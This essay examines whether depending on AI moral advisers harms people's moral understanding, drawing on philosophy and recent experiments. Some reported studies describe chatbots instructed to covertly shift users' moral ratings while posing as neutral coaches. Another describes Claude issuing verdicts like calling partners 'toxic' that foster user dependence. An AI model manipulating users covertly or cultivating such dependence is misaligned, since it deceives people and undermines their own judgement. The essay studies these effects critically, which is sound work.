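If Eleanor has only her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, she gets stuck on similar cases. Somebody offers her mussels, and a neighbour offers her eggs from hens in his garden. If meat is wrong because animals suffer, both may be fine. If it is wrong because people should not use animals at all, she should refuse both. She doesn't know which reason is right, so she has to ask her friend again. People who receive a bare verdict therefore tend to need more verdicts, which is one way occasional deference could turn into dependence.

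Sliwa objects that the friend can also give the reason, by saying that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel. This helps, but Hills points out that people can know why something is wrong and still be unable to explain a similar case. Eleanor might repeat the word "cruel" without knowing whether it applies to fishing. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* takes a position between the two, arguing that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding even if deferential testimony is not. If the friend stayed for an hour and answered Eleanor's questions, Eleanor would probably come to understand a good deal.

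A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that they would do better to ignore it. This seems right, because Eleanor can believe her friend tonight and work through the reasons next week. The verdict harms her understanding only if it stops her from thinking further.

In 2009 Hills wrote that people have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". By 2013 her claim was weaker, and she compared moral judgement to temperance. A temperate person drinks one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to do the same. Similarly, some people judge so badly that they do better to find a good adviser and do as the adviser says.

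Howell himself explains the problem with deference in terms of character. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and a belief adopted through deference may not fit with the rest. Eleanor may believe that eating meat is wrong but feel nothing when she sees pictures of a slaughterhouse. Hills replies that the feelings can come later, and that a belief reached by intuition can be just as isolated.

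### McGrath's argument from identifying experts

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, gave a different explanation in 2009. In the form that Sliwa quotes and criticises, it comes to this.

1. To defer responsibly, people need evidence that the adviser is reliable.
2. On factual questions, they can compare the adviser's answers with facts they establish in some other way.
3. On moral questions, they have no independent access to the facts and can check the answers only by their own moral reasoning.
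4. So they rarely have clear evidence that someone is a moral expert, and they rarely defer responsibly.

People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but Eleanor has no similar way to check her friend's moral judgement. She could ask him whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, but nearly everyone would get that right, so his answer wouldn't show that he is a better judge than most. To test him on disputed questions, she would have to work out the answers herself, and then she would have little need of his advice.

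Howell replies that Eleanor could test her friend on the questions she judges well and then rely on him for others. Sliwa adds that nobody chooses a doctor by asking about the open questions of medicine, since even specialists do not know the answers. She also points out that if Eleanor has no independent way to check her friend's moral judgement, she has none to check her own. McGrath's argument therefore does not explain, as it needed to, why Eleanor should prefer her own judgement to his. It is still a good reason to doubt anyone who advertises moral expertise, including a company that sells an adviser.

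*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. On this view, people could stop worrying about deferring to an AI system that judged better than they do. But they would need evidence that it did, and such evidence would be hard to get, for the reasons McGrath gives.

McGrath herself came to think that the difficulty of finding experts only partly explained the unease about moral deference. In an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, she defended a view close to Hills's, that people who merely defer cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She argued against Sliwa, among others, and against the philosopher Williamson, who in 2025 dismissed the unease as a parochial preference for autonomy.

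### Sliwa's defence of moral testimony

Sliwa thinks that critics have drawn a general conclusion from peculiar cases. Her own argument starts from ordinary ones.

1. People often do well to rely on a friend's moral advice.
2. To rely on moral advice is to accept moral testimony.
3. So there is nothing wrong in general with accepting moral testimony.

One of Sliwa's examples is an engaged couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. The couple stand to gain, so a friend who has nothing at stake may judge better. Other advisers are better because they have more experience, as a doctor who has seen many X-rays notices what a beginner misses. Hills rejects the second premise because she thinks people who take advice weigh it for themselves. Sliwa answers that weighing it again is sometimes a mistake, since the couple may talk themselves into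 asking for the money.

Sliwa agrees that Eleanor has gone wrong, but thinks this is because eating meat is controversial. Other friends, just as reliable in general, would have told her the opposite, and she could not tell who was right. A man who owns a painting that may be a Monet has the same problem if the experts disagree. In another case, a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa finds his ignorance appalling, but thinks he is right to phone, given that ignorance.

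Sliwa also describes Maria, who has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling and says that Maria "seems to have given up as an agent". But Sliwa does not count it as a case of testimony, because Maria leaves the decision to her husband instead of using what he says to make it herself.

This exception limits how far Sliwa's defence applies to people who depend on a machine. She defends people who ask a friend about a particular difficulty and then decide for themselves what to do. Someone who cannot settle any moral question without asking is more like Maria. A reader can therefore agree with Sliwa about the engaged couple and still worry about a council that no longer votes on anything without the assistant's recommendation.

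### An adviser that reasons from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would give moral advice but leave the choice of values to the user. The user enters her principles, or answers questions from which the software infers them. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they meet her principles. For example, if she cares about animals and wants to eat out, it looks for restaurants that avoid meat from intensive farms. Its advice is always conditional on her principles.

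The design adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an ideal observer that knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently, without emotion or personal interest. Unlike Firth's observer, which judges for everybody, the adviser gives verdicts that vary with its users' values. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser would increase people's autonomy because it would help them act on their own values. Shoppers who want free-range eggs, for example, often buy the wrong ones because they lack time and information.

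Eleanor's dependence on this adviser would be mostly empirical and derivative, in Howell's terms. If she had told it that she wanted to avoid animal suffering, she would rely on it to identify the farms that cause suffering, much as she relies on a map. Users would depend more deeply on the ready-made versions that Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest, such as one for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles to apply. Moral experts would also install filters, for instance to prevent advice to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the adviser might eventually lead people towards more objective moral codes, and perhaps even become a "persuader". A user who let it persuade her without understanding its reasons would be deferring to it about her ultimate values.

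*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and are not all explicit. An adviser that works from the list Eleanor entered at nineteen may serve her badly at thirty. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds that once Eleanor has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation. She never needs to see how the recommendation follows from her values, so without the adviser she would decide no better than before. He also expects people to revise their values even less often if a computer they trust has based its advice on them.

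Giubilini and Savulescu think that surprising advice would make people reconsider. A user who asked for strict utilitarian advice, and was told to give half her income to charity, might decide to give a third instead or conclude that she was not a utilitarian. This would work when the advice is shocking, but if it is only slightly at odds with what she cares about, she will probably follow it without noticing the conflict.

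Researchers have begun to build dedicated moral advisers, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models. But people who want moral advice can now ask a general-purpose chatbot, which does not usually ask for their principles first. Eleanor could ask one about meat and adopt a new ultimate value within a minute, without the safeguard that Giubilini and Savulescu considered essential to autonomy.

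### An assistant that asks questions

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an AI assistant meant to improve people's moral reasoning without doing it for them. Its method comes from Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs until they saw the weaknesses. The user suggests an answer to a moral problem, and the assistant asks about her evidence, concepts and logic. It also warns her about things that may be clouding her judgement, such as her physical state. It advises her on how to carry out her decision but does not tell her what to decide.

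Eleanor might first propose that meat is wrong because animals suffer. The assistant could ask what evidence she has that mussels suffer, whether her reason applies to a hen that lives well and dies painlessly, and whether she would also give up leather. She would need to use most of the abilities on Hills's list to answer. Afterwards she could decide about the neighbour's eggs by herself.

This assistant lets users depend on it as pupils depend on a teacher, and Lara expects that dependence to fade as they learn to make decisions alone. But some users might come to need its questions as much as other people need verdicts, like the councillors who ask who uses the land only when the question appears on their screens. Such users would still answer the questions themselves.

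Lara admits that many users will dislike having their beliefs refuted by an assistant like this, and that the method will suit only those who share, to some extent, Socrates's conviction that an unexamined life is not worth living. Others can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer instead.

Lara also wants the assistant to be neutral about values and to enforce only standards of good reasoning. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes, however, that Lara and Deckers have it evaluate whether a judgement is ethically plausible, a test that points towards substantive moral content. The choice of questions can also influence people. If the assistant always asks Eleanor about the hens and never about the farm workers, her reasons will be well examined but will concern only the hens. But because she can state these reasons, a friend who works on a farm can tell her what she has left out.

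### Parents, clergy and books

Defenders of AI advisers can reply that people have always taken moral verdicts from others. Children take them from parents, believers from clergy, and readers from books of advice. Deference is not corrupting in itself, since nearly everyone first learned right from wrong by believing adults. But an AI adviser differs from these older sources in ways that could make dependence on it more harmful.

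An adviser may serve millions of people, who would then share its mistakes. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether to sell the car park, a question with a right answer, and each follows a different friend who is right 60% of the time. If the friends make their mistakes independently, the majority will vote the right way about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all the residents follow one adviser that is right 60% of the time, that falls to 60%. The true difference would be smaller, because real friends read the same newspapers and share prejudices, and an adviser that was right 99% of the time would still do better than they would. Churches have also given millions of people the same verdict. Rival chatbots may disagree with each other, but the danger grows as more people use fewer systems.

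A shared adviser could also hide disagreement. On Sliwa's account, Eleanor should have hesitated because thoughtful people disagree about meat. If all her friends had consulted the same adviser, they might have told her the same thing, and she would have thought the question was settled. Lara and Deckers argue that moral progress requires dissent, and that nineteenth-century views about slavery and the role of women would not have changed if people had let a machine that applied those views make their moral decisions.

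AI advisers are also always available. Someone who has to wait until Sunday to speak to her priest has several days to think, and may find that she no longer needs to ask. Sliwa values advice partly because it ends deliberation, but someone who can consult an adviser at any moment can get an answer before she has deliberated at all. Books are always available too, but the reader of a book of maxims has to work out how they apply to her own case, which is the kind of practice that Hills thinks builds understanding. Constant availability also has benefits. In another of Sliwa's examples, a girl suspects that her friends' teasing of a new classmate has become bullying. If she is still worrying about it at midnight, a chatbot may be the only adviser she can reach.

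Lara and Deckers warn that the designers of a moral machine might use it to further their own ends. Clergy and parents have interests too. Manipulation matters a great deal in practice, although Howell considers it a distraction from the philosophical puzzle, because borrowing a moral belief would seem odd even if a brain scan had proved that the other person sincerely held it. Eleanor probably knows whether her friend is a vegetarian and can allow for it, but she cannot inspect how a company trained its model. Lara also describes systems that learn from each user's past behaviour how to make some options more appealing to that person. A company that earns money from use has little reason to build a Socratic assistant that its customers will stop needing.

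### What developers say

Developers publish rules that address some of these concerns, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Published rules give Eleanor some of the information about her adviser that she already has about her friend.

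OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, encourages models to give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". If a model followed this rule when Eleanor asked about meat, it would give her arguments without pushing her towards a conclusion. That would reduce the risk of one company's opinions spreading to millions of users. The rule does less to prevent dependence, because most moral questions are not politically sensitive. Eleanor could still ask every day whether she had been fair to her sister and do whatever the model recommended.

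A rule against this kind of dependence would be hard to write. If a user asks the model to stop listing considerations and just say what she should do, following her instruction means giving a verdict. But if she has asked for one every day this month, asking her a question might do more for her judgement than giving her another verdict.

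## Experiments on chatbots and people's moral judgements

Whether a chatbot gives Eleanor a verdict or asks her a question matters only if its reply affects what she thinks. In April 2026, two research groups reported experiments in which talking to a chatbot changed people's moral verdicts, and both said the change lasted at least two weeks. Earlier that year, a third group measured how often people leave moral verdicts to a chatbot in ordinary use.

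### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. For each one, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. The conversation was about the behaviour in four of the eight rounds, and about something neutral in the other four, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight descriptions once more.

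The researchers had instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. They also told it to pose as a neutral "dialogue coach" and never reveal what it was doing. To make someone stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm or the duties of a person's role. To make someone more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure and chances to put things right.

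The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who were pushed in both directions and completed the follow-up. Cohen's *d*, the effect size, is the change from the first rating divided by the spread of the ratings.

| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later | *d* just after | *d* two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.27 |
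| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | – | – |

The effect sizes make the shifts look larger than they were. By the usual conventions, 0.74 is close to a large effect, but here it represents a shift of four tenths of a point on a nine-point scale. A small spread in scores makes *d* large, and the spread here is small partly because each score averages several ratings that all began on the same side of 5. Among all 47 people who came back, ratings pushed towards leniency fell by half a point at first and by two thirds of a point after two weeks. Ratings pushed towards strictness moved more, by one and a quarter points. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

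A more serious problem is that the ratings might have moved this way without any persuasion. A rating reflects partly a settled view and partly chance, so people who give a very high or very low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot chose its direction based on the first rating and always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where chance would have taken the ratings anyway. The neutral rounds in the table cannot rule this out because they combine high and low ratings, whose opposite changes cancel out.

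Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral rounds into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. The contrast was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). So the immediate effect is probably real, at least towards strictness. But the neutral conversations never discussed the behaviour in question, so some of the effect may come from spending five minutes thinking about it.

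The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed, even though nobody had argued against the ratings in the neutral rounds. They do not compare the change from first rating to last in both sets, which would show how much of the gap remained.

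It is also not obvious that anyone's ultimate values changed, despite the paper's title. A participant who judges the teacher less harshly after considering how exhausted he must have been has changed her view of one act, but she may care about children as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently.

### Chatbots that argue from duty or from consequences

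Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing at random which way the chatbot would argue. They instructed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue from different moral theories. One argued from duties, like deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results. The other argued from consequences, like utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that does most for everyone's well-being. The researchers preregistered both studies, recording their plans before collecting any data.

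In the first study, participants answered twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered all twenty alone once more. The final analysis included 124 of the 160 people recruited.

Lyu and colleagues scored the answers using process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. A single dilemma cannot show whether someone who refuses to do harm for the greater good cares a lot about duty or little about consequences. The method therefore uses ten dilemmas in which the harm brings a large benefit and ten in which similar harm brings much less. For example, participants might judge whether a guard may break a prisoner's arm to find a bomb that would kill twenty people, and whether he may do so to find a stolen bicycle. Someone guided by duty would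 reject both, while someone guided by consequences would reject breaking an arm for the bicycle but might accept it for the bomb.

Let *U* be the probability that consequences decide a person's answer, and *D* the probability that duty decides it when consequences do not. In cases like the bicycle, both considerations lead to refusal, so she refuses with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. In cases like the bomb, only duty does, so she refuses with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Rearranging gives:

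- *U* = share of bicycle cases refused − share of bomb cases refused
- *D* = share of bomb cases refused ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who refuses in nine of the ten bicycle cases and six of the ten bomb cases has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude the few participants who always followed consequences, because their *U* was 1 and calculating *D* would have meant dividing by zero.

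The next table gives the first study's average scores in standardised form, where 1 is roughly the typical spread between people.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty (*D*) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Consequences (*U*) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty (*D*) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences (*U*) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

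Each chatbot raised the score for the view it argued for by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other score. Two weeks later, about 70% of the gain in the duty score and 80% of the gain in the consequences score remained. Regression to the mean cannot explain these gains, because the groups started with nearly identical scores and then diverged. The study had no group without a chatbot, but answering the same questions repeatedly should have affected both groups alike.

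Lyu and colleagues infer from the persistence that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the participants answered the same twenty dilemmas every time, so someone who remembered refusing to break the prisoner's arm could refuse again without remembering why. On Hills's account, moral understanding would also require her to handle a similar case that she had not yet discussed.

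The second study partly tested this. Its 274 American participants either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them alone. They then rated how far they agreed with eleven policies that neither chatbot had discussed, and how likely they were to vote for them. People who had talked to the duty chatbot had duty scores about 0.6 higher than those who had answered alone, and this time their consequences scores were about 0.6 lower. The consequences chatbot raised the consequences score by a similar amount.

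Lyu and colleagues estimate that the duty chatbot, by raising people's duty scores, reduced agreement with ten of the eleven policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced willingness to vote for all eleven. The policies included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, the torture of terrorists and a ban on most private gun ownership, so people had not simply moved to the left or the right. The researchers suggest that thinking about duty makes people reluctant to endorse any change that might be wrong. They found no comparable effect from the consequences chatbot, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

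The policy estimates are less certain than the changes in the scores because they multiply the chatbot's effect on duty scores by the association between those scores and people's views on policy. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, but people with high duty scores may differ from others in many ways, some of which could explain their policy views. If the result holds up, an assistant could influence how a council votes on its car park by how it discusses quite different matters.

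### Moral verdicts in ordinary conversations

In both experiments, researchers told the chatbots which side to take. Sharma and colleagues instead studied conversations that people had with Claude outside any experiment, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude.

They call a value judgement distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. In one example, someone discusses a plan to clear a local forest with an assistant. The person knows the forest is ecologically important, but pressure they don't notice changes their sense of what matters and leads them to think that economic needs should override protecting it.

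The researchers counted conversations with the potential for distortion, meaning that users delegated moral verdicts to the assistant. They could not count actual distortion directly, because a transcript rarely reveals somebody's authentic values. A quick filter removed conversations of little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a written scale. Helping a user work out her own values counted as no potential. A user who asked over eight messages whether she had been selfish in a family quarrel about her sister's wedding would count as moderate. One who sought verdicts on her divorce, her children and her career, and said she trusted the assistant's judgement more than her own, would count as severe.

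In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports severe potential for value judgement distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate potential in 1 in 210 and mild potential in 1 in 70. At a hundred million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate the scale of a large chatbot, there would be roughly 48,000 conversations with severe potential daily. The rates are approximate because they rely on a model's ratings, which matched a human's exactly in only 74% of fifty test conversations and were within one level in 96%.

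The risk is concentrated in personal matters. Software development made up about 40% of conversations but rarely posed it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, as did about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. In typical severe cases involving value judgements, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the user accepted the description and asked for more. Users nearly always sought these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong". Anthropic therefore describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement, and says that Claude gave the verdicts when it could have redirected them.

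Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the personal topics, so a change in what people talk about cannot fully explain the increase. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will give a thumbs down for them, and personal conversations will make up more of the remaining rated conversations.

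Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to lead them to judge or act against their own values. This is a concern if companies train their models on user approval. Approval was below average when the conversation contained signs, such as regret, that users had already judged or acted against their values.

The scale measures whether a user asked for moral verdicts and received them, so these findings do not establish how many people were harmed. This is moral deference in Howell's sense, and it can bring people closer to their values as well as further away. A woman who asks ten times whether she is right to leave a violent husband, and hears each time that she is, may be finding the courage to do what she has long thought right. Sharma and colleagues searched the December conversations for signs of actual distortion and found some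 for beliefs and actions but none for value judgements. They do not find this reassuring, because they saw each conversation in isolation, and a user who regretted a verdict a month later would have had little reason to go back and tell Claude.

### A changed verdict and a weakened capacity

These three studies measured whether people changed their verdicts or delegated them. To measure moral judgement as a capacity, researchers would instead need to test how well a person adjusts their verdicts to differences between cases.

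Suppose someone rates the judge who hears his friend's case at 8, the teacher with the ruler at 7, and a footballer who passes only to his friends at 4. After talking to a chatbot, she rates them 7, 6 and 3. She has become more lenient, but she distinguishes the three cases as well as before. Someone whose capacity had weakened would distinguish cases less well, and might give the judge the same rating whether the defendant was his friend or a stranger. A researcher who looked only at average ratings could not tell these two people apart, and might even find no change in the one whose judgement had got worse.

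Process dissociation comes closer to measuring capacity, because *U* reflects how much a person's answers depend on what a harmful act would achieve. In Lyu and colleagues' second study, people who had talked to the duty chatbot had lower *U* scores, so they distinguished less between harm that prevents a disaster and harm that gains little. A utilitarian would say they had become less able to see something important, while a Kantian might say they had stopped being distracted by it. The scores alone cannot show which description is right, so they cannot show that the chatbot did any damage.

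Good moral judgement also requires a willingness to change one's mind in response to a good argument. A student in Hong Kong might have given the judge a low rating because she was thinking only about his loyalty to his friend. If she raised her rating after the chatbot asked what the victim would think on learning of the friendship, she would be judging better. A thoughtful friend might mention most of the considerations that Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to raise.

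The verdicts depended on which chatbot a participant was given, and that should worry people. Lyu and colleagues' two groups discussed the same dilemmas and moved apart, and where duty and consequences conflict, they cannot both have been moving towards the right answer. Two juries would also move apart if they heard only opposing barristers, one each, but jurors know that a barrister is paid to argue for one side and can allow for it. Teng and colleagues' participants believed they were talking to a neutral partner, and they rated it no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but the ratings are only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

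### Whether the reasons make a difference

If people change their moral judgements because of the reasons a chatbot gives, its advice should have less influence without those reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read a question to ChatGPT about sacrificing one person to save five, along with its answer. They then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Some saw ChatGPT's advice with its argument, and others saw the same advice without the argument.

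When ChatGPT's advice included the argument, 70% of participants advised in favour of the sacrifice thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The argument made no significant difference, nor did it when the researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". The results with the argument closely matched those of an experiment the same researchers published in 2023.

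People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.3 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it did not (3.5). The argument seems to have made them more comfortable with a verdict they would have accepted anyway. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas distressing and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. This may be less true of the questions people ask a chatbot about their own lives. The participants also read a fixed answer to somebody else's question, so the experiment cannot show whether reasons matter more in a conversation, where people can object and get a reply.

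A Russian experiment found the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, asked 165 people to answer a series of dilemmas, either alone or after hearing answers that went against what most people in their culture would say. Some heard these answers from six actors posing as fellow participants. Others heard them from a supposed AI system, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The supposed AI had more influence when it added a sentence or two of justification. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people averaged 1.23 with the justifications, 1.56 without them, and 1.12 with the six actors.

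Even this does not show that people were weighing reasons. The justifications included the claim that, under the principle of double effect, permissibility depends on intent and not on outcome. Someone who has never heard of double effect might agree with the chatbot because it seems to know philosophy, without assessing the argument.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, describe another possibility, that people check an argument for obvious flaws and accept it as "good enough" if they find none. They showed 130 people in Japan, 74 of them aged 65 or over, ChatGPT's arguments against the verdicts they had just given on two trolley dilemmas. About a third of participants reversed their verdict on each dilemma. In the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge, older people who reversed their verdict had scored lower on almost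 every part of an intelligence test than those who did not. This would be surprising if only the strength of the argument mattered, so some of them may have given way because they could not think of a reply. But the researchers did not preregister the study or include a group that answered twice without seeing an argument. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, particularly those who had found the decision difficult.

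### An experiment that could tell reasons from adoption

No independent group appears to have repeated either of the April experiments yet. A repetition would be useful, and more informative if it varied the quality of the reasons. Persuasion researchers have compared strong and weak arguments since around 1980, and the same method would work here.

Participants would first rate a set of moral cases, and a random draw would decide whether the chatbot argued for a stricter or a more lenient verdict in each. Some participants would get only the chatbot's verdict, some would also get sound reasons for it, and others would get reasons that were just as long and fluent but irrelevant or fallacious. Philosophers who disagreed about the verdicts would grade the reasons beforehand, so that reasons would not count as sound just because they supported a conclusion the researchers liked. Another group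 would think about the cases alone for as long as the conversations lasted, to show how far ratings move without a chatbot.

If sound reasons moved ratings by a point, and bad reasons and bare verdicts hardly moved them, people would be responding to the arguments. If all three moved ratings by a point, people would be adopting whatever the chatbot said. To check that people had understood the sound reasons, the researchers could later retract one. For example, the chatbot might defend the teacher by saying that the student had agreed to the rule about the ruler, and participants might then learn that he had not. Those who had become more lenient because of the supposed agreement should become stricter again, while those who had merely adopted the verdict would have no reason to change their ratings.

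This would still not distinguish sensible deference to a reliable chatbot from uncritical adoption of its verdict. The researchers could separate the two by telling half the participants in advance that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot would take. The toss doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, so people who weigh reasons should still respond to a sound one. But it does make the chatbot's verdict uninformative, so anyone who knows about the toss and still follows the verdict is not deferring to a better judge.

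## Values that adapt to the technology

The chatbots in these experiments changed people's verdicts by discussing the cases with them. A technology can also change what people value without presenting any arguments. This may have happened to the town council that came to value thorough preparation over open argument.

We cannot tell from the members' satisfaction whether such a change is a discovery or a loss. Philosophers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed, often through Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

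### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form because their available options have changed, not because they have reconsidered what is good. His model was the fox in La Fontaine's version of the fable. The starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, finds that he can't reach them, and declares that they are too green and fit only for louts.

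Elster used the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox doesn't want the grapes, so on this view he loses nothing if somebody fences them off. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so it is hard to see how his indifference could justify the fence. Similarly, if a council could no longer manage without its assistant and then lost interest in the old kind of meeting, it could not justify renewing the contract by saying that nobody misses those meetings.

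People can stop wanting something in more than one way, and Breakey argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) that critics have failed to distinguish them. Suppose a firm starts to expect its staff to answer messages in the evening. Anna finds that longing for free evenings only makes her miserable, so she trains herself to want other things. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who advised it. Ben decides that free evenings were never any good to anyone. Like the fox in the fable who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, he has no evidence for his belief. Carla still wants her evenings but has concluded that what she wants doesn't matter. All three have stopped complaining, and the firm's staff survey would probably record them as content.

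Breakey defends people like Anna because wanting what one cannot get brings disappointment and anxiety. Adults are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly, an example he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. This is good advice for Anna, but her contentment is poor evidence about the firm's policy, since she would have made herself equally content with a worse one. Breakey accepts adaptive preferences as the person's own but is cautious about giving them certain roles in politics. His caution matters more as dependence deepens, because the harder a technology is to give up, the more sensible it is for each user to stop wanting life without it, and the weaker their satisfaction is as evidence about whether adopting it was a good idea.

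### Reverse adaptation

The fox only gives something up, but the political theorist Langdon Winner was more interested in the new ends people acquire. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that large technical systems often involve what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People usually suppose that they start with an end and then look for a tool that serves it.

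Winner thought values adapt to technology partly because people carry the standards of technical work into the rest of their lives. Speed and efficiency make sense on an assembly line. When he was writing, speed-reading courses applied them to books, judging reading by words per minute and comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and ponder what they found insightful, which would be a waste of time by the courses' standards.

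Measurement can have a similar effect. American colleges used computer-scored multiple-choice tests to measure how well applicants had been educated. Pupils then spent much of their last school year practising what the tests could score. Winner quotes an official of the testing organisation who had heard from teachers that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it.

In both cases something with only instrumental value has become an ultimate value, or has crowded one out. The sociologist Robert Merton described the same change when he wrote that "'Know-how' takes on an ultimate value", in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes in its introduction to Winner's book. If councillors who bought an assistant to save time now praise a meeting just for being short, they have forgotten why they wanted to save time.

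Ends also become more specific. According to Winner, the wish to communicate turns into a need for telephone service, and then into support for everything that keeps a national telephone network running. Sentesy, building on Grant and McLuhan, makes a similar point about cameras in *How Technology Changes Our Idea of the Good*. A culture that produces cameras also comes to value having countless photographs, so its members are inclined to use a camera before they consider whether they should.

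Winner accepted that people really feel the resulting needs, such as the need for an automatic garage door opener. He objected that these needs are not autonomous, since people have them largely because some industry required customers who did. He conceded that human needs have always depended on what was available, but argued that companies now stimulate needs far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. This argument describes advertisers fairly, but it leaves out the council, whose members' values may have drifted without anybody trying to influence them.

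Winner also did not show how common reverse adaptation is. He suggested that someone might work out how much of the American federal budget, or of consumer spending, fits his description and how much fits the ordinary picture of tools serving ends, but he left that work to others. He said he was not arguing that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong, so a reader who finds his examples convincing still needs a way to tell a bad change of ends from a good one.

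### Two lives and two sets of weights

People often come to like a technology because they have tried it and learned what it does. A councillor who dreaded using the assistant, then finds that it explains drainage law clearly, has learned something about the assistant but still wants the same things from council work. Breakey distinguishes such cases from adaptive preferences because people can learn the satisfactions of many activities only by taking part in them.

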